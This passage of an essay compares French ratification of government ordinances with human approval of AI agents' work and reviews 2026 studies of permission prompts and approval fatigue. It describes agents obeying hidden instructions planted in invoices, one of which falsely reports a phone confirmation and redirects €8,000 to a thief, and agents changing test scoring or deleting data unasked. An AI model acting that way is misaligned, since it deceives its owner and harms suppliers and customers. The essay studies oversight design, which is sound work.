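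Ferracci's defence is reasonable for many of the 21, since it would be odd to spend a day debating the short-time work rules of spring 2020. But even after an ordinance's rules have expired, ratification changes how people can challenge what was done under them. The list also included the ordinance of 2 May 2020 on works-council deadlines, which had amended an article that the Conseil d'État annulled in May 2021 for exceeding the enabling act. Sixteen months later, the government was asking Parliament to ratify amendments to an article that, legally, had never existed. A member who had looked into this item alone would have had good reason to ask for an explanation, but it was easy to miss among 21 items in one article.

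Parliament has also ratified ordinances through a bill devoted mainly to them. On 23 September 2017 the government published five ordinances reforming labour law, on subjects such as collective bargaining and staff representation. Four days later it tabled a single bill to ratify them, and the Sénat dates the resulting law 29 March 2018. Because the ordinances all belonged to one reform, members who disliked it could easily find it in the bill and debate it.

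### Does Parliament deliberate?

A vote alone is not evidence of deliberation. A ratifier deliberates, in a sense that would support the third premise, if it knows what the delegate did, has time to consider it, can refuse or amend the result without unacceptable consequences, is independent of the delegate, and answers to someone for its decision.

Parliament has fairly good access to the text of an ordinance, because the government has to publish it before it can take effect. Most ordinances are also short. They average 11.8 articles, but this excludes annexes, and the 2022 ordinance on the prison code has 11 articles and an annex of 321 (Sénat, 2022). Understanding an ordinance's effects is harder. The government must normally attach an impact study to a bill, setting out its expected consequences, but for a bill that ratifies an ordinance, the study has to cover only the provisions that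 the bill alters. One advantage of deciding afterwards is that, after 535 days, there should be real experience of how an ordinance works, but the government doesn't have to collect evidence of this for the vote.

Parliament also has less time to deliberate than those 535 days suggest. For most of them, the bill sits untouched in one of the two houses. Members need a place on the agenda and some weeks to prepare. They had about six months for the 2017 labour reform, but less than four weeks before the debate in the chamber for the 21 ordinances of 2022, when they also had to study the rest of the labour bill.

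The best evidence that Parliament deliberates rather than rubber-stamps is that it often changes the ordinances it ratifies. Between 2007 and 2022, 49.7 percent of ratifications altered the ordinance. Only 14.5 percent changed its text directly. The others changed provisions that the ordinance had placed in a code, which has much the same effect. When there was a change, members of Parliament proposed at least one of the amendments in 74.7 percent of cases.

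The share of ratifications that changed the ordinance also rose, from 34.7 percent in the first term to 53.6 percent in the second and 66.2 percent in the third. Parliament was ratifying far fewer ordinances by then, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean closer scrutiny. As a share of all ordinances published in each term, those changed on ratification rose from 28 percent to 33 percent and then fell to 13 percent. Over the whole period, Parliament ratified about 133 of the 773 published ordinances (17 percent) with at least one amendment from its own members. An amendment also shows only that someone had studied the provision it changed. The government wrote the more than forty corrections to the code in the customs bill.

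Rejecting an ordinance is much harder than amending it. By the time Parliament votes, people have usually been following the ordinance for more than a year. After 535 days, companies have signed contracts and officials have taken decisions under the new rules, and Carpentier observes that the need for legal certainty leaves members little room. Members who dislike an ordinance must also decide what should replace it. The six senators who attacked the senior civil service reform in 2021 could agree to reject the ordinance, but they disagreed completely about which reform they wanted and could not have written a better one together.

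Parliament is also not very independent of the government. French governments normally depend on a majority in the National Assembly, and that majority has little reason to schedule a debate that might embarrass its ministers. The Senate is more independent and complains more, but it can't force the Assembly to vote, and when the two houses disagree, the government can let the Assembly decide alone.

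But a more independent parliament doesn't necessarily ratify more ordinances. In June 2022 the government lost its absolute majority in the National Assembly, so its opponents could now hope to defeat or rewrite a ratification bill. That gave the government another reason to leave such bills waiting, which may help to explain why the ratification rate stayed low. The government also issued far fewer ordinances, 73 in a little over four years compared with 350 in the five years before, so a lack of parliamentary time is a weaker excuse than it used to be.

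To hold members of Parliament accountable, voters need a decision to judge. Someone who objects to one of the 21 ordinances in the labour bill can't tell whether a deputy supported it, accepted it for the sake of the rest of the bill, or never noticed it. When Parliament doesn't vote at all, deputies can blame the government for the ordinance, and the government can reply that Parliament authorised it.

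The third premise is therefore true of some French ratifications. The labour reform of 2017 is a plausible example, as are many of the ratifications that members amended. The premise is false of most ordinances, because Parliament never gets as far as consenting to them. Article 5 of the labour bill also shows that Parliament can expressly consent with very little examination.

### Why ratification bills wait

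The Constitution doesn't oblige the government to schedule ratification votes, and the government has practical reasons not to. A vote on an ordinance already in force uses parliamentary time that could go to a new bill. Many ordinances extend existing rules to overseas territories or carry out European directives, and few members are eager to debate them. Others, like most of those in the 2022 labour bill, have already served their purpose.

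A less creditable reason is that a debate exposes the ordinance to amendments. In the third term, two out of three ratifications led to a change. A minister who already has the text they wanted risks losing part of it by asking Parliament to ratify it. This probably matters most for controversial ordinances, which most need a debate. The government left the ratification bill for the senior civil service reform off the agenda, even though the reform was neither obscure nor expired.

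The Senate complains that the exception has become the rule. In 2021 it protested that ratification was far from systematic and was declining, even though Parliament could no longer ratify implicitly. In 2022 it called the third-term ratification rate worrying. The government's practical reasons justify spending little time on technical or expired ordinances, perhaps by ratifying similar ones together. But they don't justify leaving four out of five ordinances without a vote at the end of a term, since excluding the Covid-19 ordinances hardly improves the rate.

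### Which approvals of an agent's work are ratifications?

AI agent products mostly ask for approval before the agent acts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 used approval prompts, and 14 let users write policies for the agent to follow. None of the survey's five categories of safeguard covers approval of finished work. Some products offer a review afterwards, but the survey suggests that designers and researchers have concentrated on permission in advance.

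| What the person approves | When | Nearest French equivalent | Is it ratification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Just before it happens | A vote on a finished bill | No |
| A plan | Before the work starts | An enabling act with detailed limits | No |
| A session | Before the work starts, until the session closes | An enabling act with a short delegation period | No |
| "Always allow" | Before all later actions of the same type | An enabling act with no end date, which Article 38 rules out | No |
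| A result, in a review afterwards | Once it has taken effect | Ratification of an ordinance | Yes, if the person expressly keeps that result |

Approval of one action can be the most informed of the four kinds of prior approval, because the agent has already settled what it will do if allowed. If the prompt contains the full text of an email and the address, the owner can refuse it with almost no effort. The difficulty is the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens. A person who answers prompts one by one may also never see how the actions fit together. The owner might approve several actions that each seem harmless but together give a second agent lasting access to the accounts.

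A plan shows how the parts fit together but leaves out details that nobody knows yet. An owner who approves a plan to "remind late payers and set up a weekly follow-up" has consented to the purpose of the follow-up, but not to its wording or its list of recipients. If the agent then includes a customer who is disputing an invoice in court, the owner still has that choice to ratify or reject.

A session approval contains even less information about individual results. An owner who lets an agent work freely in the accounts until the evening limits how long it can act but doesn't see what changes it will make. This is a convenient delegation, but it would be a mistake to record it later as the owner's consent to every setting the agent changed that afternoon.

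"Always allow" is the furthest from ratification because it permits things the agent hasn't done yet, although users often click it after seeing one good result. An owner who has read and liked one reminder may allow all future emails, and the next might contain a threat of legal action. This is as if Parliament responded to one good ordinance by letting the government legislate on the subject forever. Wang and colleagues found that "Always allow" rules and session-wide approvals only widen an agent's scope, and that just two of the 21 products, Cursor and OpenClaw, gave users any way to narrow it again.

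Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards counts as ratification only if the review ends in a decision. Many programs log an agent's actions, but an owner doesn't consent to them by reading the log, just as a deputy doesn't ratify an ordinance by reading it in the official journal. An "undo" button that disappears after thirty days doesn't produce ratification either, because the result stays if the owner does nothing. Recording this as "approved" would bring back implicit ratification in an even weaker form, since Parliament at least had to vote on an amendment.

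Software might also predict the owner's consent. Wang and colleagues mention AutoPermissions, a system that predicts from context whether users will approve a request and is right 85.1 percent of the time. They suggest using such predictions to draft policies that a person then edits. This seems right, because about one prediction in seven is wrong. Predictions can help decide which results the owner sees first, but only the owner can ratify them.

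For some work, prior approval of the finished result is better than ratification. Programmers often let an agent write its changes in a separate copy of the code. A colleague then reads the changes and decides whether to merge them into the version that customers use. The colleague can examine complete work instead of a plan, and rejecting it causes little disruption because nobody relies on it yet. The French equivalent is an ordinary bill, which the government drafts and Parliament can amend or reject before it becomes law.

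For the Monday emails, the agent could likewise prepare the job and leave it switched off until the owner returned. Ratification is useful for results that have to take effect before the owner can look at them, such as a new backup schedule after a disk has failed, or a temporary block on a customer account that someone has broken into. The owner decides soon afterwards whether to keep what the agent did.

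### Asking an owner to ratify

In some ways a shop owner is a better ratifier than Parliament. The owner doesn't depend on the agent for a job or a majority, and loses money if a bad result stays in place. If the system suspends the result until the owner decides, the owner can usually refuse it with little disruption. This is less true in a large company, where an employee may have to approve the work of an agent that their manager chose. An employee whose bonus depends on how many invoices the agent collects isn't independent either.

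A member of Parliament can read the ordinance itself, but the agent's owner may see only the agent's description of its work. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its description will probably repeat the mistake. For the Monday emails, the system should therefore get the full text, recipients, schedule and number already sent directly from the accounting service. The agent can add an explanation, but the owner should be able to tell which part the agent wrote.

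After its week in the accounts, the agent left a scheduled job and a credential, among other things. A single "keep all" button would have the owner approve them together, like the ordinances in the labour bill. That would be reasonable for thirty identical reminders, but the owner should be asked separately about a credential because it is a power to act. The owner should also be able to keep the job but remove a customer from it, just as Parliament can amend an ordinance when ratifying it. If the only choices are "keep" and "delete", an owner who finds the emails useful will probably accept a few wrong recipients.

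None of this guarantees that the owner will read the message, and experiments on human approvers give reason to doubt it. The system can at least record both the decision and what it showed the owner. If the owner later discovers that the emails also went to the customer in the court case, the record will show whether that name was on the list when the owner clicked "keep". Under the standard of section 4.06, the owner's consent would cover the disputed customer if the name was there, even if the owner hadn't opened the list. If the system had left the name out and the owner had no reason to suspect it, the owner would have to decide again.

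## What ratification protects from challenge

In August 2004 a man identified in the ruling only as René A. asked the Conseil d'État to annul an ordinance extending a law on dangerous driving to French territories in the Pacific. Four months later Parliament ratified the ordinance in one article of a statute on simplifying the law. The Conseil d'État (2006) held that it had nothing left to decide, and it did not consider whether the ordinance had been lawful when René A. sued. It also refused him the 500,000 Pacific francs (about €4,200) he had claimed in costs, because the state had not lost the case.

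Under the fourth premise, what the delegator has examined may be protected from later challenge. René A.'s case ended because Parliament had voted, and the judges did not ask whether anyone had examined the ordinance before the vote.

### Youth, purgatory and transfiguration

An ordinance can pass through three legal periods, which Carpentier, in *Du système au bric-à-brac*, calls youth, purgatory and transfiguration. Youth lasts until the delegation period ends. Purgatory lasts from then until Parliament ratifies the ordinance, and most recent ordinances have never been ratified. Transfiguration is ratification, which gives the ordinance the rank of a statute from the day it was signed.

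People can challenge an ordinance directly or indirectly. A direct challenge asks the Conseil d'État to annul the ordinance for everyone, and the claimant normally has two months from publication to bring it. In an indirect challenge, someone contesting a decision made under the ordinance, such as a fine, argues that the ordinance itself is unlawful. There is no such deadline for this argument. If the court agrees, it ignores the ordinance in that case, but the ordinance stays in force.

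Carpentier counts six grounds on which an unratified ordinance may be unlawful:

- The government made an error of competence, form or procedure. Since 2018, litigants have been able to raise errors of form and procedure only in a direct challenge.
- It exceeded the enabling act.
- It broke a general principle of law, one of the largely unwritten rules that French courts apply to the administration.
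- It broke a treaty.
- It broke a constitutional rule that does not protect individual rights.
- It violated a constitutional right or freedom.

A litigant can claim during a case that a statute in force violates constitutional rights, using a separate procedure called the *question prioritaire de constitutionnalité* (QPC). The Conseil d'État or the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, sends only the new or serious claims to the Constitutional Council. If the Council agrees with the litigant, it repeals the provision for everyone, immediately or from a later date that it sets.

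| Period | Direct challenge | Indirect challenge | Constitutional rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | Conseil d'État, on all six grounds | Any court, though a civil court may have to consult the administrative courts | The same courts, with no QPC |
| Purgatory | Conseil d'État, on every ground except constitutional rights | As in youth, except for constitutional rights | Constitutional Council, through a QPC |
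| After ratification | None | Any court, but only for breach of a treaty | Constitutional Council, through a QPC |

The customs code has been awaiting ratification since 18 July 2026. For now, an importer fined under it can argue that the government changed the substance of customs law more than the enabling act allowed. Once Parliament ratifies the code, courts will no longer hear that argument, even if the fine was imposed before the vote.

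### Three decisions in 2020

Until 2020, the end of the delegation period made little difference to litigants. They could no longer ask the government to repeal a provision and sue if it refused, but they could otherwise make the same arguments in the same courts. The Constitutional Council would not hear a QPC against an unratified ordinance, having ruled in February 2012 that such provisions were not legislative.

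The Constitutional Council changed its position on 28 May 2020, in a case brought by an environmental association, Force 5. The association challenged an article of the energy code on permits for power stations because it did not provide for public consultation. Under France's Environment Charter, which is part of the Constitution, only "the law" can set the conditions for public participation. The government had created a general consultation procedure in an ordinance of August 2013, but Parliament had never ratified it. The Council held that once the delegation period ended, on 1 September 2013, the ordinance's provisions "must be regarded as legislative provisions" and therefore met the Charter's requirement. The association had not challenged the ordinance itself, and the Council relied on it to uphold the energy code article from that date.

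The Conseil d'État did not follow at once. In June it refused to refer a QPC against an unratified ordinance. On 1 July it ruled on a direct challenge by the architects' professional body to an ordinance whose delegation period had already ended (Conseil d'État, 2020).

Two days later the Constitutional Council ruled on QPCs that Sofiane A. and another man had raised about the rules on pretrial detention during the epidemic. These concerned the enabling act, because the delegation period was still running when the Cour de cassation referred them. The Council upheld the act, finding that it did not prevent a judge from taking part when a detention was extended and that any violation could come only from the ordinance. It added that after the delegation period, litigants could contest an ordinance's compliance with constitutional rights only through a QPC.

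In January 2021 the Constitutional Council used this new power against the same ordinance and struck down its automatic extensions of pretrial detention. But it ruled that nobody could use the decision to contest extensions already made.

The Constitutional Council's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-851/852 QPC du 3 juillet 2020* (2020) gives several reasons for the change. After the delegation period, only Parliament can amend or repeal these provisions, so they resemble a statute at least as much as an administrative act. A QPC can also remove an unconstitutional provision, whereas an indirect challenge leaves it in force for everyone else. Finally, the Council can strike down a violation that originates in the enabling act, which ordinary courts cannot do because they may not review a statute against the Constitution.

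Carpentier finds the first reason unconvincing. He argues that if an ordinance is legislative because it can change statutes, it must be legislative from the day it is signed, not only once the delegation period ends. He suspects the Council was reluctant to give up its review of so much law, since the government issued 125 ordinances in 2020 while Parliament passed only 46 statutes.

The Conseil d'État settled the division of work on 16 December 2020 in *Fédération CFDT des Finances et autres*, the unions' challenge to compulsory leave for state employees. It accepted that challenges based on constitutional rights now required a QPC, but kept the other five grounds for the administrative courts. It also left itself some discretion. Equality, for example, is a constitutional right, a treaty right and a general principle of law, so if a claimant invokes it without naming a source, the judge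 may choose one that does not require a QPC. The Conseil d'État may also annul an ordinance on another ground, such as excess of the enabling act, without first referring a QPC that the claimant has raised.

The unions lost. They had argued, among other things, that the enabling act covered days off for reduced working time but not annual leave. The judges agreed that the annual leave rules went beyond the act, but held that this did not matter because the government could have made those rules without Parliament's permission.

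### Does the change reward governments that avoid ratification?

Dutheillet de Lamothe thought Force 5 called into question both Parliament's right to ratify and citizens' right to a remedy, according to the title of his June 2020 article. The first complaint has lasted longer. In *Amendement n° CL24*, Balanant, Brocard and colleagues (2024) argued that the government would no longer be obliged to have its ordinances ratified, since they would belong to the domain of statute with or without ratification. The deputies proposed, as the Senate had in 2021, that ordinances lapse after eighteen months without ratification, but then withdrew the amendment.

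Their argument overstates what changed in 2020. Article 38 had never required the government to obtain ratification, only to table a bill, and ratification rates were falling well before then. An ordinance also does not gain the full rank of a statute when the delegation period ends. According to the Conseil d'État's press release on the December ruling, the decision aimed in part to ensure that litigants lost no legal protection, and an unratified ordinance can still be annulled.

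But the critics are right about Force 5 itself. The Environment Charter requires the law to set the rules on public participation, presumably so that elected representatives decide them. The Constitutional Council nevertheless accepted rules that Parliament had never voted on. A government can now leave a ratification bill untouched and still get one of the benefits of a statute.

Even before 2020, the government gained little from having an ordinance ratified. The most dangerous challenge is a direct one, which can annul the ordinance for everyone, but claimants must normally bring it within two months. Parliament usually takes far longer than that to ratify, and by then either nobody has sued or the Conseil d'État has often had time to rule. The government has little reason to spend parliamentary time on ending the indirect challenges that remain.

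### What happened in the courts

In a search he describes as incomplete, Carpentier found 61 decisions that the Constitutional Council made on ordinances between 3 July 2020 and 20 October 2024. Of these, 28 concerned ratified ordinances and 26 concerned unratified ones. Two concerned ratifying statutes, and the other five ordinances made under other powers, some of them from the 1940s. Litigants therefore adopted the new route quickly.

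Claimants continued to argue that the government had exceeded an enabling act, and sometimes won, as in the works-council case. Carpentier found 72 decisions of the Conseil d'État on unratified ordinances between 16 December 2020 and 20 October 2024, in 59 cases. Nobody raised a QPC in 30 of the cases, and the Conseil d'État referred one to the Constitutional Council only 16 times. Carpentier had predicted in an earlier article that the Conseil d'État would gladly use its power to annul an ordinance without referring the QPC, but he found no case in which it had.

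The number of cases has since fallen, but so has the number of ordinances.

| Year | Ordinances issued | Constitutional Council decisions on unratified ordinances | Conseil d'État decisions on direct challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 125 | 3 (from 3 July) | 5 (from 16 December) |
| 2021 | 91 | 8 | 14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 8 | 12 |
| 2023 | 23 | 3 | 7 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 (to 20 October) | 1 (to 20 October) |

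Carpentier also thinks the later ordinances were less controversial. The counts are only partial evidence that litigants lost nothing, because they show that people kept using both routes but not how often those people won.

In six cases the Conseil d'État refused to consider a constitutional argument because the claimant had not put it in a separate document, as a QPC requires. Two of those claimants had sued before the December ruling introduced the requirement. Even a careful lawyer can choose the wrong procedure, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a provision is a minor rule that the government could have made by decree. A QPC is inadmissible against such a rule, while an ordinary constitutional argument is inadmissible against any other provision.

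Carpentier thinks the critics may prove partly right in practice. Courts now rarely mention whether an ordinance has been ratified, and sometimes cite only the code article that contains its provisions. He concludes that ratification no longer seems essential to an ordinance's survival.

### What ratification takes away

A dispute with Amazon shows what a litigant can still argue while an ordinance awaits ratification. A French association of consumer-goods makers sued the company under a rule that the government had put in the commercial code by a 2019 ordinance. Amazon argued that the rule violated constitutional rights and that the government had exceeded its enabling act. On 10 May 2022 the Paris commercial court referred both questions to other courts. The constitutional question went through the Cour de cassation to the Constitutional Council, which upheld the rule in October. The question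 about the enabling act went to the Conseil d'État, which rejected Amazon's argument in December.

If Parliament had ratified the ordinance, Amazon could have raised only the constitutional question (QPC). It could not have used a QPC to argue that the government exceeded its powers, because the limits in an enabling act are not constitutional rights. Ratification reasonably ends such arguments. Parliament set the limits and could have passed the measure itself, so it can forgive the government for exceeding them.

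This reason does not cover every argument that ratification removes. In March 2021 an administrative appeal court in Paris refused to apply part of an unratified ordinance in a case brought by the telecoms company Orange, because the provision broke the general principle that administrative rules may not be retroactive. The constitutional rule against retroactive statutes is much narrower and mainly concerns punishment. Ratification would therefore have deprived Orange of an argument that concerned its own protection, not only the relationship between Parliament and the government.

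Ratification also reduces what a successful challenge can achieve. When the Constitutional Council strikes down part of an unratified ordinance with immediate effect, the Conseil d'État can annul that part as if it had never existed. It did so in July 2022 in a case brought by a civil servants' union. For a ratified ordinance, the usual remedy is repeal from the date of the Council's decision.

### The limits of the protection

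A ratified ordinance can still be challenged. Litigants can contest its constitutionality through a QPC decades later, and in 2017 the Constitutional Council ruled on a royal ordinance of 1828 about the pay of clergy in French Guiana. Any court can also refuse to apply a ratified ordinance that conflicts with a treaty giving rights to individuals. But the litigant needs a dispute in which the provision applies. Litigants can no longer seek annulment directly, and AP-HP's *Conseil d'État, 13 juin 2018, n° 408325* (2018), a note by the Paris public hospitals, records that raising a QPC does not revive such claims.

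The right to a fair trial also limits what ratification can protect. When Parliament ratifies an ordinance during a lawsuit, it can decide the case in the government's favour before the judges do. In its Hoffer decision of December 2000, reproduced by the Revue générale du droit, the Conseil d'État held that ratification ends a challenge only "in principle". A minister explained in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale that the exception is a ratifying statute that breaches the fair trial guarantee in Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights.

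The exception did not help René A. The judges repeated the words "in principle" but did not discuss whether Parliament's vote had been fair to him. Although the claimant loses either way, an article in a general statute on simplification looks less suspect than one aimed at a particular lawsuit.

Parliament sometimes passes a validation statute, which retroactively cures a legal defect expressly to block lawsuits based on it. The Sénat explains that the civil code's ban on retroactive laws does not prevent this, because one statute can set aside another, but that Parliament cannot do it in criminal matters. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Zielinski v. France* (1999) that a legislature may interfere in a pending case only on compelling grounds of general interest.

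Ratification narrows what courts may review, but Parliament can still amend or repeal a ratified ordinance at any time, as it can any other statute. The government has less freedom after ratification. Before it, the government can change an ordinance's minor rules by decree. Afterwards, it must first ask the Constitutional Council to confirm that those rules lie outside the domain of statute.

### Three meanings of "final"

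Accounting software might mark an agent's result as "final" once the owner has approved it. The label could mean that the agent can no longer alter the result, that nobody will review it again, or that the people it affects can't contest it. These protections have different drawbacks, and a designer can choose one without the others.

Preventing the agent from altering the result is the easiest protection to justify. France applies the equivalent restriction when the delegation period ends, whether or not Parliament has ratified anything, so the protection doesn't depend on careful examination. The owner's approval of Monday's emails is worth very little if the agent can still rewrite them on Tuesday. The restriction should also apply to any other agent that the first one directs.

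Like the French bar on amending ordinances, the lock can preserve mistakes. An agent that finds a wrong address in the Monday emails cannot change it, but it can send the owner a draft correction. The owner can approve the correction in seconds, whereas a French minister may wait years for a place on Parliament's agenda.

A promise not to review the result again can sensibly mean that the owner won't be asked every week whether to keep the same emails, since repeated questions waste attention. It should not prevent the owner from reopening the decision, because the owner may learn something new, a customer may complain, or the facts behind the approval may change. A company could reasonably require a second signature before anyone alters approved accounts, but somebody must always have the power to alter them. Parliament likewise keeps the power to change every ordinance it ratifies.

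Ratification is hardest to defend when it prevents affected people from contesting the result. Suppose the agent sends weekly payment reminders to a customer who says she has already paid. The owner's approval proves that the owner wanted the reminders sent, but not that she owes the money. She took no part in the approval and may not know that it happened. If the shop answers her complaint with "a human approved this", it tells her who is responsible but doesn't address whether she paid.

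Approval can properly settle only whether the agent had permission. Suppose the agent exceeded its grant by offering a customer three months to pay, and the owner knowingly approved the offer. The owner shouldn't be able to withdraw it later because the agent lacked authority. This protects the customer, whereas in France ratification ends challenges based on the limits of the delegation, which helps the government against people like René A., who had no part in the ratification vote.

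A deadline for complaints can be fair if people know about the decision. The government publishes its ordinances, so a two-month limit on direct challenges gives organisations such as unions a chance to object. Customers usually can't see the agent settings that affect them, so any deadline for their complaints should start when the shop tells them what the agent did. It shouldn't apply to legal rights that the shop has no power to shorten.

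### An approval won by deception

Suppose the shop's agent reads an invoice from a camera supplier. A thief has added text to the file in white letters on a white background. The text tells the agent to replace the supplier's bank details in the shop's accounts and to report that the supplier confirmed the change by telephone. The agent obeys. The owner receives a message showing the old and new account numbers and the supposed telephone call, compares the numbers with the invoice, and clicks "keep". The software marks the new details as final. Over the next two months the shop pays €8,000 to the thief, until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

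The owner did examine the result, so the third premise holds here about as well as it ever will. The fourth still fails, because the examination could not reveal the lie. The owner did not know that nobody had telephoned and had no reason to suspect it, so the approval would not bind the owner under the American rule on ratification without knowledge.

The lock on the agent should stay in place. The agent has already accepted one false instruction and may accept another, and it might overwrite the evidence, so it is a poor choice to repair the damage. It should still be able to warn the owner if it detects something wrong, but a person should call the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice, confirm the old bank details, and then restore them.

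An approval obtained by fraud should lose its protection from further review, however the software labels it and however much time has passed. French administrative law has a similar rule for individual decisions. According to a case summary in the University of Texas School of Law's *Conseil d'Etat*, the court held in 2002 that a decision obtained by fraud creates no rights and that the administration may withdraw it even after the normal deadline. Until it is withdrawn, other authorities must respect its legal consequences. For the shop, this would mean that the bookkeeper who made the two payments was not wrong to rely on the approved details, but that the owner can cancel them as soon as the fraud comes to light.

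The supplier must also keep its right to complain, so ratification must not protect against challenges from affected people. The supplier delivered its cameras and never agreed to the new account, so it can demand its €8,000 however carefully the owner read the message. The shop will have to pursue the thief or the bank for its loss.

A ratified ordinance would be harder to undo in court. If a government misled Parliament about an ordinance and Parliament ratified it, a litigant could not use a QPC to overturn the vote merely because of the deception, since a QPC protects rights and not the quality of parliamentary procedure. The remedy would be for Parliament to repeal the ordinance. This limit on court challenges is tolerable only because Parliament remains free to repeal an ordinance after ratifying it. Software that prevented the owner from reopening an approval would remove the equivalent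 remedy.

An approval can be reopened without reversing all its effects. Suppose the hidden text had instead told the agent to offer every customer a 20 percent discount and to report that the supplier would cover the cost. The owner approves, and forty customers buy cameras before the supplier denies having agreed. The owner should be able to end the discount immediately. But the customers accepted the shop's public offer in good faith and had no way to discover the trick, so they should keep their cameras at the price they paid.

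## Do people examine what agents ask them to approve?

The shop owner who approved the thief's bank details had compared the account numbers with the invoice. Many approvals of agents' work involve less effort. Several 2026 studies of people who use AI agents test the third premise, that the delegator examines the results before consenting.

Like Parliament, these users need knowledge, time, the power to refuse, independence and accountability to deliberate properly. Most of the evidence concerns prompts that appear before an agent acts. An owner who reviews results later, at a convenient time, may do better than someone an agent interrupts every few minutes.

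### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent.

These rates are less alarming than they look, because most commands are harmless and even a careful reviewer would approve most prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Under the ordinary settings, 720 of them would have interrupted a user to ask for approval. A separate AI reviewer refused seven of those. If that reviewer was right every time, someone who approved all 720 without looking would have been right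 in 99 percent of cases, but would have approved seven actions that should have been refused.

To test whether people examine requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment and planted a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through each session. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts.

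Anthropic has a stake in this result, which it published to explain why software would now screen most commands in the user's place. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, so real users may be more careful.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as no longer paying close attention to what one approves. People often blame this fatigue for failures like these, and it could explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent. It does not explain well why roughly 83 percent approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they had seen many prompts.

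### What the approver knows

Even attentive approvers may lack the information they need to judge a request. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). The reports describe coding agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking them. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, and some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains.

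People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a session where nothing went wrong, so the counts don't measure how often approval fails. They do suggest that better prompts would not have helped many of these users, who had stopped receiving prompts.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it would help to provide more information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

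Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens, with twenty people per screen. Everyone judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, which gave 960 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
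| Also the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around their combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The statement linked to the relevant log entries, but the volunteer had to decide whether the transfer broke the rule.

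Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the cumulative consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, volunteers' approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the plain log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

The results also varied with the type of violation. When the violation was visible in the request itself, volunteers approved 7 of 40 with the consequence screen and 10 of 40 with the log. When only the earlier steps could reveal it, they approved 22 of 80 with the consequence screen and 29 of 80 with the log. When it involved a dependency across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. One sentence is plausibly too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, but these groups are small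 and overlap.

An agent may make some decisions without asking anyone, such as changing how a test scores its results or deleting saved data while tidying up. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. They gave eight AI models the record up to the objection and asked them to find the decisions that the user should check. The best model scored 0.52 out of 1. The users objected, presumably because they knew what they wanted, but only after the agent had made its choice.

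Approvers may also disagree about what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), reviewers who judged the risk of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Some approvals that an experimenter counts as wrong may therefore reflect differences in how much risk people accept.

### How long people look

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their good habits in surveys, so respondents were probably less careful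 than they reported.

Deadlines also affect how closely people look. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver some code and said, "I'm not going to read anything." The plan was to let the agent write the code, test whether it worked and release it. More information doesn't help someone in this position. Of the respondents, 42.1 percent said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or the amount of text.

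Turan describes reviewers' attention as limited, so unnecessary prompts make the necessary ones less effective. Suppose one system requires its reviewer to check five actions a day and another requires five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer may approve a dangerous one out of habit, even though that system appears safer because a person checks more actions.

Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them off. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any command that runs a Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. Since August, Anthropic has made an automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans, so these figures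 describe how people behaved when prompts were the norm.

Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had set a permanent rule that allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with restrictions off.

### Rules written in advance

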